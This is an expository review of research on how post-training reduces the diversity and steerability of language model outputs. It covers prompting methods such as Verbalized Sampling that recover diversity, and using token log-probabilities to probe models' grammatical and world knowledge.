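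An AI judge may rate stories differently from a human reader, and Karouzos and colleagues treat these results as supplementary. Still, a gap this wide suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor. Some of the variety that disappeared was probably text that nobody would have wanted, such as stories that were incoherent or didn't follow the prompt. The researchers couldn't measure how much, because no automatic test can identify a good story.

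### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

Researchers can separate the two effects when a program can check the answers. Suppose a base model gives sixteen answers to a problem, one correct and fifteen wrong in different ways. Training that removes the mistakes will make its answers much more alike without removing any correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity on six tasks, both for all answers and for the correct ones only.

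By their estimate, less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, came from narrowing among correct programs. The figure was 38% on MBPP (another programming set), 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. These shares are rough, and the averages in the study's appendix imply higher ones for Think, about 70% on grade-school mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The measure for correct answers also leaves out any problem that a model solved less than twice, so the base model's figure covers fewer problems, and probably easier ones.

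The grade-school problems also show how little a model's usual answer can reveal about its knowledge. The base model got 56% right on the first attempt, but for 95% of the problems, at least one of its 16 attempts was right. Taking its most common answer to each problem gave 80%. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems, and post-training mostly made it more reliable. Think gained only 0.4 points from taking the most common answer, because its 16 attempts were nearly identical.

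That similarity makes repeated attempts less useful. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (88% versus 81%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98% versus 96%).

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, and concluded that this never restored variety. Their results support that conclusion for most of the tasks, but not for summaries. When Think summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, winning 13% of comparisons with a reference summary instead of 38%, so some of the added variety may have been error. For stories, diversity rose only from 0.20 to 0.25.

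### More examples and larger models

Olmo 3 shows that much of the loss can occur at SFT. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story by eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and the team measured how widely the labels varied.

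Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. Among instruction-tuned models the trend reversed, and with ordinary prompting the largest models wrote the least varied stories. Size alone evidently doesn't reduce variety. When they fine-tuned models themselves, variety fell as the number of supervised fine-tuning examples rose, and the models that predicted the fine-tuning data best were the least varied. They infer that larger models become narrower because they fit a narrow dataset more closely.

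One experiment tested this account by trying to keep SFT from changing what a model writes about. Each pretraining document began with a short annotation listing its topic and other features. During fine-tuning, an annotation also came before each answer, but the model was trained to predict only the answer. After training, the model wrote its own annotation and then an answer to match. The choice of subject thus came mainly from pretraining, and the manner of answering from fine-tuning. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary SFT and the base model.

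That is good evidence that ordinary SFT teaches a model both how to answer and which few subjects to answer with. It doesn't test Benzon's claim about fairy tales, because "Once upon a time" had already set the genre.

### Predictability and house style

A model's stories can differ from one another and still be conventional, so Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable each story was. They gave ten prompts for very short fiction to every checkpoint of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and collected 20 stories per prompt from each checkpoint. They then used a base model from the other family to compute each story's average surprise (negative log-probability) per token.

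Almost all the change came at SFT, which reduced surprise by 9.2% for OLMo-2's stories and 24.9% for Zephyr's. After DPO, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. DPO therefore didn't make the stories more predictable to an outside base model in these two families, as it should have if typicality bias were the main force in preference training.

DPO did change the stories in another way. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared how predictable each story was to the model family's final model and to its base model. Between SFT and DPO, OLMo-2's stories shifted by 0.45 on this measure, meaning the final model's probability per token rose by a factor of about 1.6 relative to the base model's. Zephyr's shifted by 0.19, but this is weaker evidence because Zephyr's final model is its DPO model, so it was scoring its own stories. For these models, SFT made the fiction more conventional, and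 DPO moved it further toward the final model's style.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with AI judges of fiction. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two texts was more creative, one fine-tuned judge preferred a word-scrambled story to the original 87% of the time. Every judge passed the same test when asked which text was better. These were small models, so the result doesn't discredit GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts, but it shows that changing one word in the question can change a judge's answers a lot.

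Studies of particular stylistic habits are harder to interpret. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in essays from 13 models, then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a sample of training text. The average ratio did not differ significantly between base and instruction-tuned models in four pairs, and Mahapatra concluded that post-training doesn't cause the familiar AI style.

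The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, from 8 to 105 in the smallest OLMo-2 model, from 4 to 11 in one Llama model and from 3 to 7 in Mistral. It fell slightly, from 12 to 11, in the other Llama model. Each average covers 24 features, so one extreme feature can dominate it. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text, which accounts for 87 of the 105. When the ratios vary this much, a test can easily miss a real difference. The Mistral pair also compares a base model from one release with an instruction-tuned model from another, and all 15 prompts asked for expository essays.

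Mahapatra rightly points out that the choice of comparison text matters. Essays contain more headers and lists than the average document, so a model that had learned its training documents perfectly would still use more of them than average when asked for an essay. Some supposed chatbot habits also appear in base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of "delve into", about 178 times the rate in the comparison text. However, that text was a stand-in for Llama's own training data, which Meta has not released. Newer base models may also have learned the phrase from chatbot text on the web.

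Post-training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5 per 1,000 words, and the instruction-tuned version used none. GPT-4.1 used more than ten per 1,000 words, compared with an average of about three in a small set of published human essays. The comparison with Llama's base model rests on only ten samples, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many em dashes GPT-4.1's base model uses. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat "AI style" as one thing that every company's post-training adds.

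### Models that vary too much

All these comparisons use the base model as the standard, but a base model may not be as varied as people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses human answers as the standard instead. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are, and divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model effectively offers half as many choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than people.

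The experiments began with four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The study calls them "base models" because it fine-tunes them further, but they had already been through post-training. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much less varied than those of real respondents. The fourth model's answers were close to the human level of variation.

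On programming problems, both Gemma models' programs varied less than those written by humans, and both Qwen models' programs varied more. The typical ratios of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. This suggests that post-training doesn't always leave a model too narrow, but the comparison is uneven. The human programs had all been accepted as correct solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore be mistakes, like the base model's on HumanEval.

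Further SFT on human answers moved all four models toward the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio came within 10% of 1. Training on only a few examples made the best-calibrated model much narrower, but training on more brought it back toward the human level.

More SFT data increased variety in the surveys but reduced it in Springer and colleagues' stories. These results are consistent if SFT moves a model's variety toward that of its training examples. The survey answers were more varied than those most of the models gave, while the instruction data in the story experiments were less varied than what the models had learned in pretraining.

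### Which stage deserves the blame

In stories, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of the loss of variety in both Olmo 3 lines and almost all the loss of surprise in OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The claim that RLHF makes models bland is therefore roughly right if RLHF means all of post-training, but mostly wrong about these models' stories if it means learning from preferences.

Preference training has a clearer effect on summaries. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than half of the base model's variety on news summaries. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, PPO made summaries of Reddit posts more alike than they were after SFT. That experiment is the only one here that isolates RLHF in the narrow sense, and it did not test stories, so PPO against a reward model could still narrow fiction much more than DPO did in Olmo 3.

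Imitation doesn't necessarily make a model less varied, since SFT on varied human answers can make it more varied. The examples matter more, including who wrote them. Think learned from the answers of two finished models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had habits from their own post-training. Some of what looks like an effect of SFT in Olmo may therefore come from another developer's reinforcement learning, passed on through those answers. The same may have happened with text-davinci-002. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune three copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two models, one with answers from ten models and one with answers from people, and then give every copy the same preference training.

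This also limits what we can infer from Olmo about the ChatGPT of early 2023. InstructGPT, the model most like ChatGPT with a published training recipe, learned from far fewer demonstrations, which were human-written, and then went through PPO. SFT may therefore have narrowed its outputs less than it narrowed Olmo's, while the reward model may have narrowed them more.

Karouzos and colleagues also acknowledge that their variety scores can show that the range of answers narrowed, but not which perspectives are missing. Their base model wrote more varied stories than the assistants did, but nobody sorted the stories by genre, so we don't know how many were fairy tales.

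## Whether prompting can bring back what the defaults hide

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of narrowing. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model stops following instructions to take another perspective. A model can have a narrow default and still be easy to steer. In the paper's example, a cooking assistant might suggest a recipe with animal products whenever a request leaves the diet open, but switch to a vegan one for a user who mentions being vegan. The Olmo 3 results measured defaults, so they don't show whether the missing answers are gone or a different prompt could bring them back.

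Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether prompting can bring back what a chat model's defaults hide. In one, chat models that kept giving the same answer could still describe the full range of answers. In the other, models trained toward one side of a question could no longer take the other side when told to.

### A random number and a 70/30 split

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's chat model gpt-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. They made 200 separate calls at temperature 1. The model answered 42 in 78% of them, and 85 of the hundred numbers never came up. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model avoided it but answered 37 in 52% of calls. Janus had found the same bias in text-davinci-002, which most often answered 97.

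The team then told gpt-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the instruction, but only to pick a single answer.

Jang and colleagues score such failures by total variation distance. For observed proportions P and target proportions Q, it is

½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

summed over the possible answers x. In the 70/30 case, gpt-4o's share of A is 0.30 too high and its share of B is 0.30 too low, so the distance is 0.30. In other words, 30 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the target. Zero is a perfect match, and one means that the two distributions have no answers in common. The distance also depends on the target. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.30 here, but 0.50 on a fair coin and 0.80 on an even spread over five options.

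A higher temperature would not fix this. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, the log-probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Bringing those odds down to 7:3 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction the gap was only 6.5, so stating the probabilities skewed the output further toward one answer.

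Better wording did not help much either. Jang and colleagues tested eight prompts that requested one draw per call, on five target distributions. One prompt named the bias and told the model to counteract it, and another supplied twenty sample answers in the right proportions. The average distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the eight prompts. Two more prompts asked gpt-4o to describe the distribution in a single call, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities. The average distance was 0.03 for each.

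One of the failed prompts told the model to think of a number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the answer. In the 70/30 case, any number up to 0.7 meant A and anything higher meant B. gpt-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but its numbers, which were meant to be random, all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

Even in the successful lists, the model was writing out a pattern with the right proportions, a task with one good answer, rather than drawing at random. For a fair coin, it tended to alternate heads and tails, and the order of the items hardly changed from one list to the next. When the prompt asked for a list of only one item, the model failed again.

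These descriptions are weak evidence of what the model learned in pretraining, because the prompt contained the target percentages, 70% and 30%, and the model could have copied them into its answer.

### How much comes from post-training

Base models have the same weakness in a milder form. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their chat versions on five stated target distributions. The base models' average distances from the targets were 0.19 to 0.20, while the chat versions' were 0.34 for Llama 3.1, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen2.5. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with 200 draws, and a model that always gave the likeliest answer would average 0.54. Qwen's chat model matched that second figure, so it had lost all useful variation on these targets. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so RLHF isn't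 necessary for the effect.

In the OLMo-2 family, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO added about as much as SFT. In short fiction from the same models, nearly all the loss of surprise came at SFT, so the effect of a stage again depends on the task.

Some of the difference in these comparisons could come from the prompts. The base models received three worked examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the chat models received only the question, in their chat template.

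Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using the same prompt throughout. They subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's, then added increasing fractions of the difference to the base model. For instance, if training had moved a weight from 2.0 to 2.4, adding half the change would give 2.2. The table shows the average distance from the target.

| Share of the weight change added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
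|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to chat | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Only the weights differ within each row, so the change in weights must cause the rise. The last column goes beyond any model the developers trained, so it may include other kinds of damage. The prompt also affects the score. Qwen's finished chat model scored 0.459 with worked examples and 0.540 through its chat template without them.

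Not all further training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained from the same base model on trillions more tokens that are not instructions, and its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of any one part of post-training, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, because each OLMo-2 stage builds on the ones before it.

### Simulated survey respondents

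The survey experiment is a better test of stored knowledge. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and researchers have since used language models to stand in for people in surveys. A prompt describes a person, the model answers as that person, and the researcher pools the answers of many such personas. The same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced OpinionQA, a standard test built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Jang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that simulated opinions lean toward those of particular demographic groups.

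In one experiment, gpt-4o answered 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answers under each of 100 personas, which specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance between the pooled answers and Pew's results was 0.46. When gpt-4o was instead asked in a single call for the proportion of people who would choose each answer, the distance was 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not bring the pooled answers closer to Pew's results (0.48).

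For 57% of the persona and question pairs, the model gave the same answer on all 50 calls. This loses the disagreement among the many people who fit a persona with six attributes, though a single real person might answer that consistently.

This time the prompt did not contain the target, so gpt-4o must have contained information about American opinion that its simulated respondents did not reflect. That information is rough, since 22 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the target. But even on the 25 questions it described worst, the description was more accurate than the pooled personas (0.34 against 0.49). The result doesn't show that the information came from pretraining. Published poll results could have entered at any stage of training, and outsiders have no gpt-4o base model for comparison.

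For studies that need an answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes to spacing and punctuation did almost nothing. Any added variety might help a model this repetitive, so they checked where the answers had moved. In the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the same model gave when describing the population fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and the answers ended up closer to that distribution than to an even spread. Rewording and rearranging the prompt therefore recovered some of the variety that the personas lacked.

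However, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of 340 real respondents and found that prompts which improved the match to individuals could worsen the match to the population. Whether description is more accurate than pooling individual answers also depends on how the model was trained. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that description tends to be more accurate for general-purpose chat models, while pooling tends to be more accurate for models trained on data about human behaviour. One of the latter, Centaur-70B, ranked second on pooled answers and last on descriptions.

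### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested steerability with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite values, and the questions cover six pairs of such values. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects a person's attitude to uncertainty. For each of the six pairs, the team trained one copy of a model always to choose one side and another copy always to choose the other, then tested both on questions left out of the training.

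The study used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. It calls its starting models "base" models, but GPT-4.1 mini, at least, had already been through post-training. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. A question counts as steerable only if the model takes each side when told to.

| | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
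| Takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

SFT almost eliminated steerability on these multiple-choice questions, including questions on work and family, topics the training never covered. DPO and RLHF also reduced it. In GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% after DPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 2) but fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05).

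A model that fails to take the other side might be unable to tell which answer belongs to that side, or it might be able to tell but not choose it. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side's values and had the model pick the answer that expressed them. Recognition fell along with steerability, and recognition failed on most of the questions where steering failed. A small number of further training updates on recognition questions alone, with no instructions to take a side, restored both abilities and left the trained default mostly in place.

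Dierking and colleagues conclude that the loss is largely a failure of recognition, but they don't claim that this failure is the cause. Several of their results support this caution. Before any training, Llama 3.1 took both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both sides' answers on only 76%, so at least 12% of questions were steerable without passing the recognition test. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so training on one may help with the other for that reason alone.

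The recognition score can be interpreted in more than one way. A model that guessed independently for each side would pass about 25% of the questions, and a model that always picked the same answer would pass none. The trained Llama models passed 11%, which suggests that they often picked the same answer whichever side the prompt described. They may have developed a strong tendency to choose one kind of answer without losing the ability to understand the other.

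The models' free-text answers support this reading. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, told the models to argue for the untrained side, and had an AI judge rate the results from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement with the instruction. The average fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 near the end. At that point the models took both sides on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but their prose still leaned toward the assigned side. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice test would have greatly overestimated how much the models had lost.

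The KL penalty also had less effect in free text. RLHF made Llama 3.1 less steerable there at every setting, but the size of the drop depended more on the length of training than on the penalty. The models with the weakest penalty (β = 0.001) ended with an average of 5.38, compared with 4.31 for those with a penalty a hundred times stronger. But the judge rejected nearly a third of the free-text answers from the models with the stronger penalty as malformed, so the training may have damaged those models in other ways.

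### Why the results differ

The two experiments set different tasks. In one, gpt-4o had to describe public opinion. That task has one good answer, and nothing suggests that the model's training penalised giving it. The task Dierking and colleagues set required answers that their models' training had made unlikely.

The training differed even more. A commercial chat model learns from a wide range of instructions, many of which change the right answer, whereas the one-sided models went through more than a thousand updates in which the right answer always came from the same side. Dierking and colleagues designed this training to isolate one pressure and say it is not meant to represent deployed models. Their starting models, which included GPT-4.1 mini, were highly steerable on the everyday questions, so ordinary post-training can evidently leave steerability largely intact.

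Still, the experiment is less artificial than it may sound, because divided preferences can also produce a strong default. When the team trained reward models on simulated preferences split 75 to 25, the reward models favored the majority's side on most questions. With the weakest penalty, the resulting chat models chose that side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous preferences. With a 55 to 45 split, the figure was 70%. Ordinary models also show evidence of a milder loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that standard post-training can make models harder to steer through information in the prompt.

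In both experiments, a model's failure to give an answer was poor evidence that it lacked the relevant knowledge. A third result supports this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told the 1.5-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5 to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. They then trained the model by rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalizing those it produced too often, and the probability of heads fell to about 4%.

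The same method also worked on urns of coloured balls and on opinion surveys. On new prompts, one to three hours of training on a single graphics processor removed 80 to 92% of the excess distance, which is the distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56 to 69%.

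Quick recovery suggests that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge, because so little training could hardly have taught it from scratch. But it can't show exactly what the original model knew. Recognition training raised Llama's recognition score to 94%, above the 76% it started with, so the training must have taught the model something new as well as restoring a lost ability.

### Verbalized Sampling

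If a chat model can describe a range of answers better than it can produce one, users can prompt it for the description. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse partly to raters' typicality bias, call their version Verbalized Sampling. Typically, the user requests five responses, each with a probability, sampled from either the full distribution or its less likely part. The idea is that the most likely answer to a request for one joke is a particular joke, whereas a request for five jokes with probabilities makes a range of jokes the most likely answer. Jang and colleagues found that this method and their own request for a description did equally well on the OpinionQA questions.

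Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye." Ordinary prompting three times produced a story in which the familiar heroine Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting, by a measure based on text vectors. Larger models gained more. People also rated pairs of outputs as more different on a scale from 1 to 4, with the average rising from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. A plain request for a list of jokes, without probabilities, already reached 2.93, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once. The plain list reached only 2.07 for poems, so the probabilities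 seem to have helped more with those.

Other comparisons also leave doubt about whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a version of Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's plain lists covered 92.8% of the possible answers, while its lists with probabilities covered 87.2%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Very small models may gain little. In Arabi and colleagues' tests, Verbalized Sampling cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's excess distance only from 0.59 to 0.52, because the probabilities the model wrote were about as wrong as its draws.

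The most relevant test for the study of base models used Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter family with public checkpoints. On poems, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30%. After DPO, the model therefore kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 24% with direct prompting. This means that changing the prompt can recover much of the diversity missing under direct prompting.

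A chat model could match the base model's diversity score even with entirely different poems. When it writes a list of poems, it can also avoid repeating a subject, such as a lighthouse, because the earlier poems are in its context, whereas separate samples from a base model are generated without access to one another.

### What stated probabilities say about the base model

Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilities a model states for its answers can approximate the distribution it learned in pretraining. They had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities and averaged ten attempts. The result closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When prompted directly for a state, without probabilities, the model mostly answered California or Texas.

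This is good evidence that the chat model can estimate how often people mention each state. It is weaker evidence about Claude's base model, which was not part of the comparison. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which Anthropic has not released. The model could also have produced similar figures from information about the states themselves, since people presumably write more about large ones.

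A stated probability is text that the chat model generates, using weights that post-training has changed. It does not give the researcher access to the network's own token probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B described where travellers from one airport might fly, and a single response covered 34 or 35 destinations. When it named one destination per call, the answers concentrated on very few. The study treats the description as the model's beliefs about travellers and the single answers as its own best guess. Both came from the same chat model, so neither can simply be taken as the base model's distribution. (Researchers who test a model's grammar face a similar choice between asking for its verdict on a sentence and reading the probability it gives that sentence.)

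A story of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 10^-105 under the model that wrote it. If a chat model gives a story a probability of 0.1, the figure makes sense only as an estimate for stories of that kind rather than for that exact text, and the prompt doesn't specify how broad the kind is. A base model's probabilities also depend on the document it is continuing, while the chat model's figure refers to no particular document.

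If a chat model writes a good war story when told to, that is strong evidence that it can write war stories, even if it rarely does so by default. It is also decent evidence that the base model had the necessary knowledge, because post-training is usually too small to teach a whole genre. But it doesn't show how often the base model would write war stories unprompted.

Testing whether a chat model's estimates can stand in for samples from its base model would require a model family with public checkpoints for both. The chat model would estimate what share of the base model's continuations of a given opening are fairy tales, and readers would count the fairy tales among several hundred actual continuations. If the estimates closely matched the counts across many openings, they would be useful where the developer keeps the base model private. The test should include openings that the base model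 continues differently from human writers, because otherwise the chat model could get the right figure just by knowing what people write.

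## Reading a model's knowledge from its probabilities

Linguists and psychologists often study a language model by giving it a piece of text and recording the probability it assigns to each token, rather than by asking it questions. The method works on both base and chat models, but post-training changes these probabilities, and some of them no longer reflect what the model learned from its pretraining documents.

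### Comparing two sentences

A sentence's log-probability is hard to interpret on its own because every extra word lowers it, and rare words lower it more, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. Linguists therefore compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature of interest. Suppose a model gives "The keys to the cabinet are old" a log-probability of −28.4 and "The keys to the cabinet is old" a log-probability of −31.7. The difference of 3.3 makes the first sentence about 27 times as probable. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so their contributions cancel out. The singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb, so a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would prefer "is".

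Rarer words lower both totals. "The sextants in the cupola are old" might get −41.0 and the version with "is" −43.9. The difference is still 2.9 in favour of the grammatical sentence.

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether real models behave this way. They generated 1,000 new sentence pairs for each of the 67 types of grammatical contrast in BLiMP, a standard benchmark, at each of three levels of word frequency. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the rarest occur less than once in six million.

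Across seven base models, the grammatical sentence had the higher log-probability in 76.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 1.5 points lower on average with the rarest words than with common ones, although the sentences were much less probable. Accuracy fell most in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but replacing "lugged" with "lolled" makes it ungrammatical because "loll" doesn't take an object. Accuracy fell by 14 points on this kind of passive. In contrasts where the models' accuracy had fallen, three native speakers could not decide which sentence was grammatical in about a third of the pairs with the rarest words.

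White and Arase also compared three chat models with their base versions. They measured each sentence's log-probability both on its own and after a line stating that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable. In a third test, they asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and checked whether "Yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. The table shows accuracy for the base model, then the chat model.

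| Model | Raw log-probability | With introductory line | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% → 58.9% | 80.0% → 66.2% | 81.1% → 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% → 75.2% | 79.5% → 78.0% | 85.9% → 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% → 76.4% | 79.9% → 81.1% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

White and Arase's figures show that instruction tuning lowered accuracy by raw log-probability a lot for Gemma and slightly for Qwen, but raised it slightly for Llama, although they write that it lowers accuracy consistently. Gemma's chat model had clearly not lost its knowledge of grammar, since it did better than any other model on the yes-or-no question. Its raw preferences had become more erratic but not weaker. With the rarest words, the average difference in log-probability within a pair was 2.58, almost the same as the base model's 2.62, but the chat model preferred the right sentence in only 58%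 of pairs, against 76% for the base model.

One likely reason is that a bare sentence, with no chat template around it, is an unusual input for a chat model. The introductory line raised the Gemma chat model's accuracy by 7 points and the base model's by less than 3, which fits this explanation.

### Measuring a preference and asking about it

Earlier evidence had favoured measuring a model's probabilities over asking it questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. For example, they compared the probabilities each model gave to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", then asked it which sentence was better English, or whether each was a good sentence. Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate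 as asking, and the more a prompt differed from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the measured probabilities.

Hu and Levy explain the gap using a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). To answer a question about a sentence correctly, a model has to know the grammar, interpret the question, and give its verdict in the requested form. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

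Hu and Levy hold that a perfect model would give the same probabilities for the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" as it would when asked which word is most likely to come next. Wagner and Abend (2025) dispute this in *Express Your Doubts*. If "are" follows those words in 60% of documents, a perfect predictor of text gives "are" a probability of 0.6, but a model that answers the question perfectly gives it a probability of 1. A mismatch between the two numbers is therefore not a defect. This objection weakens Hu and Levy's comparison of the probabilities themselves, but not their comparison of accuracy, since both methods should still favor the grammatical sentence.

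*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to knowledge of the world. It tested the base and chat versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. In the hardest sentence pairs, two people swapped roles, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Measured by log-probability, accuracy on these pairs fell after tuning from 82% to 73% for Mistral and from 79% to 74% for Falcon, but stayed at 71% for MPT. On two easier sets of sentences, no model's accuracy changed by more than 3 percentage points.

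Asking the models gave much less consistent results. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt. The Mistral chat model scored 84% when asked which of two sentences was more plausible, which was higher than the score from its log-probabilities. With a differently worded prompt, it scored 50%, which is chance.

*FreqBLiMP*'s results suggest that asking models directly has become more reliable as models have improved. The yes-or-no question beat raw log-probability in all three chat models and in five of the seven base models. However, it failed for the smallest Gemma base model, which scored 53% when asked and 77% by log-probability. Hu and Levy's warning that a poor score from asking doesn't prove a model lacks the knowledge therefore still holds. The Gemma chat model shows that the same is true of a poor score from log-probabilities.

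The yes-or-no score is also a more lenient test than a conversation would be. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.8 for the ungrammatical one, the pair counts as correct, even though a user of the chatbot would usually see "Yes" both times.

### Surprisal and reading times

Psychologists use word probabilities to study how people read. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, usually in base 2. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. To test a model, researchers predict reading times from simple properties such as word length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal values and measure how much the prediction improves.

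Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) did this in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, using 26 models and two collections of English reading times, one recorded by eye tracking and the other from readers who revealed the text word by word. Every model's surprisal improved the predictions. They report that instruction tuning often makes the fit worse, as in LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, although the fit improved somewhat in Falcon.

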